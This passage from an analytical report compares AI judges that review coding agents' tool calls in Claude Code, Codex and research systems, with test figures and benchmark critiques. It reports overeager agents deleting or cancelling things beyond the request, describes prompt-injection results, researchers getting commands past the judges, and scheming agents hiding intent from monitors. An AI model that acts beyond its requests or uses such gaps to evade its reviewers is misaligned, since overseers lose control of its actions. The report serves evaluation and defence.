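A more concrete problem is that users chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional in May and June. If people switch to manual approval for production work, as Kunsman does, more of the manual sessions will involve production systems, where the agent can do more harm. The manual group would then look worse even if its reviewers were better. There could also be a bias in the other direction. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, so an auto mode session may include more actions and more chances for something to go wrong.

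The grading model may have shared a weakness with the judge. To decide whether the user had explicitly asked for an action, it had to interpret the user's words, which is where the judge made most of its mistakes in March. If both models interpret "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, the judge approves the action and the grader doesn't count it as unintended. The grader would make the same mistake in manual sessions, but there the same misreading wouldn't be the reason the action was approved. The production figures are therefore weaker evidence than the tester study, although they come from real work. They are consistent with the study, and a judge that did much more harm than manual approval would probably have produced a different result.

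### Injected instructions in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well the judge resists an attacker, which none of the results above measure. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios 10 times each and withheld them from Anthropic. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

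Trajectory Labs tested both products with and without their safeguards. The setting without safeguards is called bypass permissions in Claude Code and Full Access in Codex. The percentages are Anthropic's, and the counts in brackets are the whole numbers that fit them.

| Acting model | Attacks that succeed without a judge | Attacks that succeed with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average (about 2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 720 for each model) |
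| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

The Claude models in auto mode were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The count of 2,160 is based on the assumption that the 0.09% average covers the same three models.

Most of the gap between Claude Code's 0% and Codex's 5.83% comes from the acting models. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without any judge. That left auto mode only about two successful attacks to prevent, so the test provides almost no evidence of how good its judge is. The attacks succeeded about sixty times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol with its judge on as against the Claude models without one.

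The Codex figures are more informative about what a safeguard can add. Successful attacks fell from 137 with Full Access to 42 with Auto-review, a drop of about 69%. The judge doesn't account for the whole drop, because Full Access also removes the limits of the sandbox. The auto mode figures don't isolate the judge either, because auto mode includes the scanner for tool results. Comparing the two judges directly would require giving both the same tool calls from agents that an attack had already taken over.

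Auto mode's result of zero is also less certain than it looks. When something never happens in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is roughly 3/n by a common rule of thumb, or 0.4% for 720 trials. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike, so for a new kind of attack it is safer to count only the 72 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 4%.

Some details of the setup seem to favour Codex. The attackers had refined their scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Claude model than those tested, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting while the Claude models ran at "high". The browser setup may have hurt Codex, because OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks and both products used a connection built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of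 reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated Anthropic's caution that the results describe the underlying model rather than everything that might protect a real user.

The comparison was also out of date when Anthropic published it on 7 August 2026. Trajectory Labs had used the versions available on 17 July, so the 5.83% applies to an older version of Auto-review. A footnote says that OpenAI had released a new version the week before publication, which could change the results.

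A fixed set of attacks also doesn't test auto mode against an attacker who studies it and adapts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, concluded from its own experiments that evaluations of this kind of hijacking need to be adaptive, even for systems that already withstand known attacks. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in late August 2026 that injected web content got commands past auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. He also reported that Anthropic had told him auto mode was a best-effort convenience feature, not a security guarantee.

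## Codex Auto-review: a judge that investigates at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released Auto-review, the judge in Codex, in late April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026), published by OpenAI a week later, explains the design and reports how often the judge approved and denied actions. These figures measure the judge itself, which the August tests of Codex didn't isolate. Unlike the judge in Claude Code, Auto-review can look things up before it decides.

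### From request to verdict

In its usual setting, Codex lets the acting model read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands, but not use the network. A command that stays within these limits normally runs without review. The acting model must request approval to do more, such as download a software package or edit a file elsewhere on the computer. These requests go to the user by default, or to the judge if Auto-review is on.

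The judge is a separate Codex agent. It receives a shortened transcript of the session and the exact action the acting model wants to take. It can decide from these alone or investigate first. A copy of its prompt in OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* includes the instruction "Use read-only tool checks when local state matters." If the acting model asks to delete a folder outside the project, for example, the judge could list the folder's contents before deciding. OpenAI says the judge rarely makes such checks, so most verdicts depend on the transcript alone.

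OpenAI restricted what the judge could do when it introduced it in March 2026. In a mirrored copy of that code change, *Add guardian approval MVP* ("guardian" was the judge's early name), the judge runs in a read-only sandbox and can't request approvals. It also ignores the user's command rules, because a rule that allows all Python scripts, for example, could otherwise let the judge run them too. The judge can still contact any network address that the session already has permission to use.

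The judge gives a reason with its decision. In the March version it also gave a risk score, and Codex approved the action only if the score was below 80. By May, OpenAI (2026) described a rule under which the judge could approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user had authorised them clearly enough. An approval doesn't widen the sandbox, so the next request to go beyond it needs its own decision unless an existing rule allows it.

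One reason for using a separate agent, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that OpenAI trains the acting model to complete the user's task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The judge only has to decide whether the action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately.

### What a judge should be shown

Claude Code's judge receives the user's messages and the tool calls. Codex's judge also receives relevant tool outputs and the messages the acting model displays to the user. Neither receives the acting model's hidden reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

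Tool outputs can show where a detail in a command came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", Codex's judge may be able to find that name in a list in an earlier tool output and check whether the job belongs to the user. If the transcript doesn't show who owns the job, the judge may be able to find out with a read-only check.

However, tool outputs include web pages and files that an attacker may have written. Hostile text that misled the acting model may also mislead a judge that reads it. Investigating can add to this risk, because the judge may open a file that contains hostile instructions. Anthropic keeps its judge from reading such text by withholding tool outputs.

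The acting model's messages can also help the judge. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I delete the three merged branches?" and the user answers "yes". If the judge sees only the user's messages, it can't tell what the user agreed to, unless the agent asked through a tool call. Including the agent's messages gives the judge that context, but also exposes it to any false claims the agent makes about what the user wanted.

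The only experimental evidence on this comes from Anthropic, whose judge did worse on overeager actions when it was given the agent's prose and the tool results. This is only weak evidence against OpenAI's choice. Anthropic added both kinds of text at once, so it is unclear which one made the judge worse, and it published no figures. It also used a different model with different instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report no comparison between inputs.

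A judge can get some of the missing context without reading everything. A request to leave the sandbox can include the agent's own justification. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026), an early revision of the judge, made Codex report the actual reason the sandbox had refused a command, instead of presenting the agent's justification as that reason. As with Claude Code's check for unsaved work, ordinary software supplies the fact, which makes it harder for the agent or a web page to falsify. But a programmer has to anticipate which facts will matter, while a judge that can investigate may find something nobody anticipated.

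Withholding the agent's hidden reasoning keeps the judge from seeing any persuasive but mistaken argument for the action, which could influence its decision. But the judge may also miss evidence that the agent is guessing, or that it knows the user wouldn't approve.

The judge doesn't get the whole session either. The March version received a limited amount of recent history. Codex shortened long entries, including very long proposed commands, and marked where text was missing, but it passed on proposed file edits in full. A prohibition the user stated hours earlier could therefore be missing from the judge's input, much as it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a conversation.

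OpenAI's choice probably works better for honest mistakes, where the judge's main problem is missing information. Anthropic's probably works better for prompt injection, where some of the text the judge could read is hostile. To test this, one could have the same model judge the same tool calls with and without the tool outputs, in both ordinary sessions and sessions that contain prompt injection.

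### The April 2026 figures

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3.

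They also tested the judge on several sets of cases:

| Cases | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, March 2026 | Share approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Share denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds | Share denied | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all kinds | Share denied | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Share of sessions with at least one denial | 96.1% |

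The first row uses requests that OpenAI staff had approved by hand. If all of them were harmless, the judge's false positive rate was 0.9%. At that rate, it would wrongly deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests, about as many as the seven it denied in the snapshot. So all seven denials may have been mistakes, and OpenAI doesn't report how many were correct. The snapshot is still good evidence that the judge rarely interrupts people.

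OpenAI used synthetic cases for the safety tests because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. The judge missed 9.7% of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for this or the other rates.

The 99.3% recall for prompt injection covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside address. When OpenAI included the other categories, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, recall fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues write that the judge allowed most of the additional missed cases because the harm wasn't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

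That explanation is reasonable for a judge meant to stop serious harm, but OpenAI says Auto-review should also block agents from following untrusted instructions that conflict with the user's. An agent that deletes an unimportant file because a web page told it to is already following someone else's instructions, and its next action may be worse. The 90.2% figure is more relevant to a user who wants to know whether the judge detects this.

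In the MonitoringBench test, OpenAI checked whether the judge would deny at least one action in a session, which is easier than catching every dangerous action. If a session contained five dangerous requests and the judge had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would still deny at least one in 97% of such sessions. A mistaken denial of a harmless request could also count as a success. The 96.1% therefore doesn't measure recall on single tool calls.

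The 90.3% doesn't show that OpenAI's judge is better than Anthropic's, which caught 83% of overeager actions in March, because the two were tested on different kinds of cases. Anthropic used 52 real cases, many of which depended on interpreting vague requests, while OpenAI used synthetic ones, which may have been more clear-cut.

The false positive rates aren't comparable either, because the two judges review different actions. OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, while Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of ordinary tool calls, possibly including some that never reached the judge. The choice of denominator matters, since the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot are about 1% of the reviewed requests but only 0.07% of all actions.

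Even for one product, the rates depend on how an organisation sets it up. OpenAI's security team has written rules that let Codex view pull requests, inspect servers and access expected web domains without approval, so these easy requests never reach the judge. A company without such rules would send more of them to the judge and would probably see a higher approval rate, even though the judge was no better.

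### Which model gives the verdicts

In April, the judge was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose that setting, but speed was probably one reason, because a blocked command has to wait for the verdict. Unlike Anthropic's judge, OpenAI's can reason briefly about every request it receives, because most actions run inside the sandbox and never reach it.

Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user intended. The second improvement could matter a great deal, because most of the mistakes Anthropic's judge made were about consent, and a stronger model might fix them where rewording the judge's instructions didn't. This is an argument against keeping an old judge for long, although OpenAI gives no figures for estimating how much safety a team would lose by keeping one.

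The March version of Codex's code specified `gpt-5.4` as the judge. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a post on an independent blog about Codex, OpenAI replaced that name on 16 April with `codex-auto-review`, an alias that its servers match to a model. OpenAI therefore no longer needs to release a new version of Codex to switch the judge to a different model.

Vaughan inferred from the new name that OpenAI had built a smaller, specialised model for the job. That now looks doubtful, at least for April, because two weeks later OpenAI identified the judge as GPT-5.4 Thinking.

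GPT-5.4 Thinking is the last model that OpenAI appears to have publicly named as the judge, and it is unclear which model gives the verdicts now. In August, Daniel Vaughan (2026) still gave the judge's name as `codex-auto-review`. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic's August report, and that version may have had a new model, new instructions or both. On 18 November, version 0.170.0 of Codex changed the code that selects the judge, but the release notes, copied in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), don't identify a model.

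An organisation that tested Auto-review in May therefore can't tell from the name whether its results still apply, or whether the judge has been updated along with the acting models. If GPT-5.4 Thinking was still the judge in July, an older model was reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol's requests in the Trajectory Labs tests.

The judge's input has changed too. Two other items in the November release concern reusing the judge's history between reviews and reserving part of its input for certain command results. Either could affect a verdict even if OpenAI hadn't changed the model since April.

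### Denials, failures and overrides

When the judge denies a request, Codex passes the reason to the acting model and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The acting model may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, the acting model found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials.

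Codex ends the agent's turn (the work that follows one message from the user) after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Both limits apply within a single turn. An unattended Claude Code session, by contrast, now continues after repeated denials.

The limit of ten, like Claude Code's limit of twenty, catches denials that are spread out, but it is fairly high. The judge could deny nine of every 50 requests without ending the turn, as long as no three denials came in a row. That 18% denial rate is almost twenty times the rate in OpenAI's snapshot.

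In the March code, Codex blocked the action if the judge timed out, failed to start or returned a malformed answer. OpenAI's later documentation adds that Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the acting model that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might mistake a timeout for a safety objection and abandon a good plan.

In the March code, if the user's model provider didn't offer GPT-5.4, Codex used the acting model as the judge. This kept Auto-review working with other providers, but it meant that the same model proposed an action and decided whether it could run, although in a separate conversation with different instructions. OpenAI's April figures wouldn't apply to such a judge, which might be much weaker than GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since changed how Codex selects the judge at least twice, and it is unclear whether this rule still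 applies.

Users can challenge a denial by running `/approve`, which lists up to ten recent denials, and selecting one action to retry. The approval covers that exact action once. The judge then reviews the action again, with the added information that the user explicitly approved it. It can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. A company can write its own part of the policy, which takes precedence over an individual user's, so an employee can't necessarily approve an upload that the employer has forbidden.

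Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user even with Auto-review on. Organisations can also keep other decisions away from the judge with command rules that require fresh human approval, which OpenAI documented in November. These rules would suit a team that wants a person to check every change to a production server.

### Actions the judge can't recognise as dangerous

OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of judge to ever provide deterministic guarantees. Its human and AI testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands the user hadn't approved. Some attacks in the August tests also succeeded with Auto-review turned on.

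The sandbox causes a different kind of miss, because Codex normally lets the acting model edit files in the project folder without review. An agent could overwrite the only copy of someone's work there, and the action would never reach the judge. The 90.3% recall excludes such actions because it was measured on cases that did reach the judge. Narrowing the sandbox would send more of them to the judge, but it would also add delay and mistaken denials.

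Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop scheming, where a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox. Read-only checks might show that a command would delete something important, but they can't show why the agent requested it. Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional methods for this risk, including monitoring the agent's hidden reasoning, which Auto-review withholds from its judge.

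OpenAI also keeps logs of users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results. When its security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI system examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The analysis may help the team recognise a bad approval, but usually only after the action has run.

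## Downloadable judges and independent benchmarks of tool-call safety

A company that uses Codex can't tell from the name `codex-auto-review` which model judges its tool calls, and one that pins Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code will lose that judge when Anthropic retires it. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A company that has its own copy of the judge's weights avoids both problems, because nobody can withdraw that copy or replace it without the company noticing. If the judge allowed a deletion in June, the company can submit the same call to the same weights years later.

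Outsiders can also repeat a published test by downloading the same model file. With a hosted judge, they can repeat the test only while the provider offers that version.

In return, the operator has to run the judge. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs about 14 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, and it has to be available whenever an agent needs a verdict. Judges cheap enough to run this way are usually much smaller than the models Anthropic and OpenAI use. Attackers can also download the weights and practise against them unobserved. Instead of running the judge, an operator can rent a published model from a hosting company. The company then chooses the serving software, but if it drops the model, the operator can move the same weights elsewhere.

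### Judges with published weights

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes it as a model that classifies content against a given policy, and lists two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion weights. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the smaller one with a written safety policy in one message and the text to be judged in another. The model returned its reasoning and its verdict separately. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change the rules by editing it, without retraining the model. But OpenAI built the model to classify content, so anyone who uses it on tool calls has to write a suitable policy and decide how much of the session to include.

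TS-Guard was designed for tool calls. According to *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), it reads the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results, the available tools and the proposed call, and gives its verdict before the call runs. Its input is closer to that of OpenAI's judge than to that of Anthropic's.

Mou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights, and trained it on 2,193 steps from agents' logs. They had labelled 843 of these steps safe, 644 unsafe and 706 "controversial", meaning potentially unsafe. For each step, the model had to judge whether the user's request was harmful, whether the proposed call was connected to an injected instruction, and how safe the call was. The reward was 1 if all three answers were correct, and each mistake lowered it by a third of a point. Training therefore rewarded the model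 partly for identifying where a danger came from, as well as for reaching the right verdict.

All the unsafe steps in TS-Guard's training data came from malicious user requests or prompt injection. The data included no examples of an agent going beyond a harmless request on its own initiative, which is the main case Anthropic tuned its judge for.

Mou and colleagues also found that a judge's explanation can make prompt injections much less likely to succeed. In one test, injections succeeded 86.5% of the time without a judge, 26% when TS-Guard gave the agent only a safety rating, and 7% when it also passed on its analysis. An agent that receives only a refusal has to guess what was wrong, and may keep following the injected instruction in another way.

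*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces a judge that instead reads a whole transcript and decides whether the agent did anything unsafe. It can also classify where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm resulted. The laboratory published versions with 4, 7 and 8 billion weights and reports that they outperform earlier judges on several collections of transcripts, including R-Judge, an early benchmark from 2024. For a later version, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), researchers used the same kind of risk categories to collect training data, then trained the model first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

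AgentDoG is better suited to auditing than to approving calls. An operator could give it an unfinished transcript that ends with the proposed call, but if the agent did something unsafe earlier, the correct label for the transcript is still "unsafe", even if the new call is harmless. A good score on finished transcripts therefore doesn't show how well a model would decide which calls to approve or block.

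### One benchmark, three different rankings

Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench, a benchmark that tests judges on single steps, using test cases from three existing collections. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something malicious. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), an attacker's instructions lead the agent to misuse tools, about half of which are openly malicious. In AgentDojo, the attacker works through ordinary tools, such as one for sending email.

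The table gives each judge's accuracy (the share of all steps it classified correctly), with its recall in brackets. Controversial steps count as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are downloadable judges built to moderate conversations, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B are general-purpose models. The last row is calculated from the number of safe and unsafe steps in each collection.

| Judge | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
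|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 85% (97%) | 95% (94%) | 92% (89%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82% (81%) | 55% (15%) | 75% (22%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 81% (85%) | 54% (8%) | 71% (2%) |
| GPT-4o | 75% (96%) | 66% (60%) | 56% (100%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% (46%) | 60% (27%) | 80% (92%) |
| Allowing every call | 28% (0%) | 52% (0%) | 71% (0%) |

Of the eight judges that Mou and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B ranked seventh in accuracy on AgentHarm, third on ASB and second on AgentDojo. GPT-4o ranked fourth, second and seventh on the same benchmarks. Someone who compared judges on only one benchmark could easily pick the wrong one for a different kind of danger.

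A judge can also have high accuracy while missing almost every dangerous call. Qwen3Guard classified 71% of the AgentDojo steps correctly but caught only 6 of the 352 dangerous ones. It allowed almost every step, and 71% of the steps were safe. GPT-4o caught all 352 but had a lower accuracy because it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe steps. In real use, where perhaps one call in a thousand is dangerous, a judge that allowed every call would be 99.9% accurate.

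TS-Guard came first on all three collections, leading by 29 percentage points on ASB, 12 on AgentDojo and 3 on AgentHarm. ASB is also the closest of the three to TS-Guard's training data, some of which came from other subject areas of ASB. Mou and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates between the training and test cases, so TS-Guard probably hadn't memorised the answers, but it may still have learned what ASB's attacks look like.

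Recall also depends on the choice of threshold. AgentDojo has no steps labelled controversial, but TS-Guard can still return that verdict. With the same weights, cases and labels, TS-Guard's recall on AgentDojo is 89% if the operator treats "controversial" as a block and 53% if the operator treats it as permission.

Blocking on "controversial" also blocks some safe calls. The published figures imply that TS-Guard wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe steps in ASB, 7% in AgentDojo and 46% in AgentHarm. At a rate of 7%, it would wrongly block about 700 of 10,000 harmless calls, compared with about 40 for Anthropic's March judge. Its rate in ordinary programming could well be lower, since many of the safe steps in AgentDojo come from sessions under attack, but confirming that would require a test on ordinary work.

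### Other researchers test the same judges

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested several of these judges on coding agents. They compared the judges with their own system, Caper, so they had a stake in Caper's result but not in how the other judges ranked against each other.

They used two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 tasks in which a programming request can lead to a specific harm, such as a leaked password. The danger may come from injected instructions, the agent's own mistake, or a user's request that turns out to be dangerous in that particular project. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also destroys an unrelated file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command, in which the tool does no damage.

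| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Harmful commands blocked, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked, YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 19.7% | – | – |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 18.6% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Despite its high TS-Bench score, TS-Guard reduced harm on SABER by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. gpt-oss-safeguard performed similarly, but it saw only the request and the command, and might do better with more of the session.

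For the auto mode row, Wu and colleagues kept Claude Code's rules and its instructions to the judge, but replaced Anthropic's usual judge with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Auto mode also ran inside Claude Code, while the three downloadable judges were tested with a different program running the agent, so small gaps between these rows could have causes other than the judges.

On YoloFS-Ext, the judges blocked dangerous commands and their safe counterparts at almost the same rate. A judge has little basis for telling the two apart when it sees the same text for both. If the user asks for `make migrate` and the agent proposes exactly that, nothing in the text shows that the tool also deletes three database tables. A stricter judge would block more of these dangerous commands, but also more of their safe counterparts.

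Caper avoids this by first running the command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It records which files the command changed and what it tried to contact, and gives GPT-5.6 Luna a short report. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result; otherwise it restores the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in judge with Caper, keeping the same agent and judging model, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell by about a third on SABER, to 10.0%, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext.

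The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. If an agent tried to delete a branch on a shared server, Caper could report the command's attempt to contact the server, but it couldn't test the deletion and then undo it. A tool could also behave differently in the real run than it did in the copy.

Better evidence doesn't make up for a weak model, which matters when considering a small downloadable judge. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given the request and the conversation but no report of effects, it let 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. A weaker model also blocked far fewer twins with the report (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but harm didn't fall (33.3% instead of 25.5%). Apparently, the report made the weaker model more lenient in general, but the model didn't reliably detect the damage the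 report described.

On YoloFS-Ext, 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard in place, compared with 71.6% with no judge. TS-Guard blocked 39% of the agent's commands but only 8.8% of the harmful ones, so it may have been stopping the agent from inspecting the tool before running it. If so, a judge's mistaken blocks can cause harm as well as delay.

### What auto mode's judge got wrong and what it never saw

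*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code with Anthropic's own model in April 2026. The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request involved items the agent was allowed to act on and similar items it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask it to cancel the old job for ticket 4812 when a job for ticket 4819 is in the same list. The requests ranged from exact commands to hints such as "could use attention".

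Working on these requests with Sonnet 4.6, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were dangerous.

| Actions | Blocked | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, reviewed by the judge | 27 | 64 | 70% |
| Dangerous file edits, never sent to the judge | 0 | 51 | 100% |
| All dangerous actions | 27 | 115 | 81% |
| Harmless, reviewed by the judge | 22 | 47 | 68% |

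The overall miss rate of 81% therefore combines two failures. In 51 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, so the judge never reviewed the action. In the other 64, the judge reviewed the action and allowed it. If Claude Code had sent the edits to the judge, and the judge had missed 70% of them, as it did with the actions it reviewed, the overall miss rate would have fallen only to 70%. If the judge had caught every dangerous edit, the overall rate would still have been 45%.

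The 51 unreviewed edits happened largely because of how the researchers built the test. They represented the job queue and the stored files as ordinary data files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the expected command, it edited those files directly. Forty-nine of the 51 edits came from the tasks about removing stored files. A company that keeps important settings or data in the project folder would have the same gap, but not one whose job queue runs on a separate server.

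The 64 errors of judgement are more informative about the judge. It allowed 17 of the 22 dangerous branch deletions it reviewed and 15 of the 30 dangerous job cancellations. Missing information probably explains some of these errors, because the judge doesn't see the agent's lists of branches and jobs. The researchers deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones, and they warn against comparing their miss rates directly with Anthropic's 17%.

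The judge also had trouble distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones in this test. It blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones. Its blocks seem to have followed the apparent stakes of the task more than the limits of the request. When the researchers moved a task from a low-impact setting, such as a development queue, to a high-impact one, such as a production queue, the false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%, while the miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%. (These rates include the file edits.)

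Auto mode made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on, and 29.7% with permission checks switched off. Most of the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Errors in a benchmark's labels limit how accurate a judge can appear. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 12% of the labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 88%, and a true gap of ten points between two judges would measure as 7.6 points.

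The 12% figure is realistic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a fixed rule determined which targets the agent was allowed to touch, and Claude Opus then labelled each action. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44, or 88%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%.

The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, which they describe as almost perfect agreement. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. With 88% agreement, a kappa of 0.82 implies that chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time. Chance agreement would be about half if the only labels were safe and unsafe, so the researchers probably compared four categories that also recorded whether Claude Code had blocked the action. If all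 six disagreements were about safety, kappa for that question alone would be about 0.76, which is still fairly good.

Even if 12% of the 64 misses were harmless actions mislabeled as dangerous, the judge would still have missed about 67% of the dangerous actions it reviewed.

Smaller differences between judges are less reliable. SABER uses fixed rules and a language model to decide whether a task ended in harm. Wu and colleagues audited these decisions and found that SABER sometimes counted a command as harmful when the agent had only written it to a file or checked its syntax. Their corrections lowered every system's harm rate and reversed the order of two judges. TS-Guard had a lower harm rate than gpt-oss-safeguard under the original scoring (19.8% versus 21.4%), but a slightly higher one under the corrected scoring (18.8% versus 18.6%).

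People and models agree more easily on what a command does than on what a user has permitted. To check the labels in YoloFS-Ext, Wu and colleagues showed two models the complete code of each tool and every file it had changed. The models gave the expected answer in all 1,224 calls. Even the security experts in the study by Jing and colleagues disagreed about permission in some cases.

The hints in the auto mode stress test are more open to dispute. The researchers count "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" as permission to cancel that job, so they score a block as a false alarm. Anthropic's stricter instructions don't count a mere question as permission to act, so some of the 22 false alarms may have been correct blocks under those instructions.

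## Which model judges in Claude Code: version changes from March to November 2026

Between March and November 2026, Anthropic changed the model that judges tool calls in Claude Code, the rules it follows, and how some calls reach it. Error rates from the spring therefore apply to a version of the judge that most users no longer have.

### Who chose the model

According to the documentation that Willison quoted, Sonnet 4.6 was the judge for every session at launch in March, and only Anthropic could change the judge model.

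By 23 September, Anthropic had made Sonnet 5 the default judge, but any judge model it configured on its own servers took precedence. Although Sonnet 5 is an exact version, Anthropic could therefore move sessions to a different model without releasing a new version of Claude Code, much as it can with an alias.

Claude Code chose a judge the first time it needed a verdict in a session, and kept that judge until the session ended. It used Sonnet 5 if that model was available and a fallback model if not, so two sessions that started on the same afternoon could have different judges. Users could affect the choice only indirectly. For example, anyone who worked with Sonnet 4.6 also got Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

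By 24 November, according to Anthropic, Claude Code could ask the server to check proposed actions as part of the requests it already sent for the acting model, instead of always sending a separate request to a judge. Anthropic introduced this gradually for different kinds of session. The first version that supports it, 2.1.271, was out by 22 September, because Opus 5.5 was released that day and requires a later version, 2.1.280.

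It is unclear which model the server uses to judge tool calls, since Sonnet 5 is the default only for requests that Claude Code itself sends. The server's judge may also receive different input. In September, Anthropic said without qualification that the judge doesn't receive tool results, but in October it limited a similar statement to Claude Code's own requests. The server may well withhold tool results too, but customers can't assume that it does.

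Version 2.1.302 was the first to let users choose the judge, by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_MODEL` to a full model ID. Anthropic's example uses Sonnet 4.6. To check the setting, a user starts a session with a debug log, has the agent make a harmless web request, and looks in the log for the `classifier_request_started` line, which includes the model's name. If Claude Code used a different model, the log gives the reason. If the line is missing, the server may be reviewing the calls, which the user can check with the `/status` command. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0` turns server review off, so anyone who needs a known judge should probably use both settings.

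| Date | Judge | Who controlled the version |
|---|---|---|
| March | Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic |
| 23 September | Sonnet 5 by default | Anthropic, through the default and its servers; users and employers only indirectly |
| 24 November, Claude Code's own requests | Sonnet 5 by default | The user, from version 2.1.302; otherwise mostly Anthropic |
| 24 November, server review | Unclear | Anthropic, unless the user turns server review off |

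The default judge doesn't change when the `sonnet` alias moves to a newer model, so by November a programmer who chose `sonnet` on Anthropic's own service could have Sonnet 5.5's commands checked by its predecessor, Sonnet 5.

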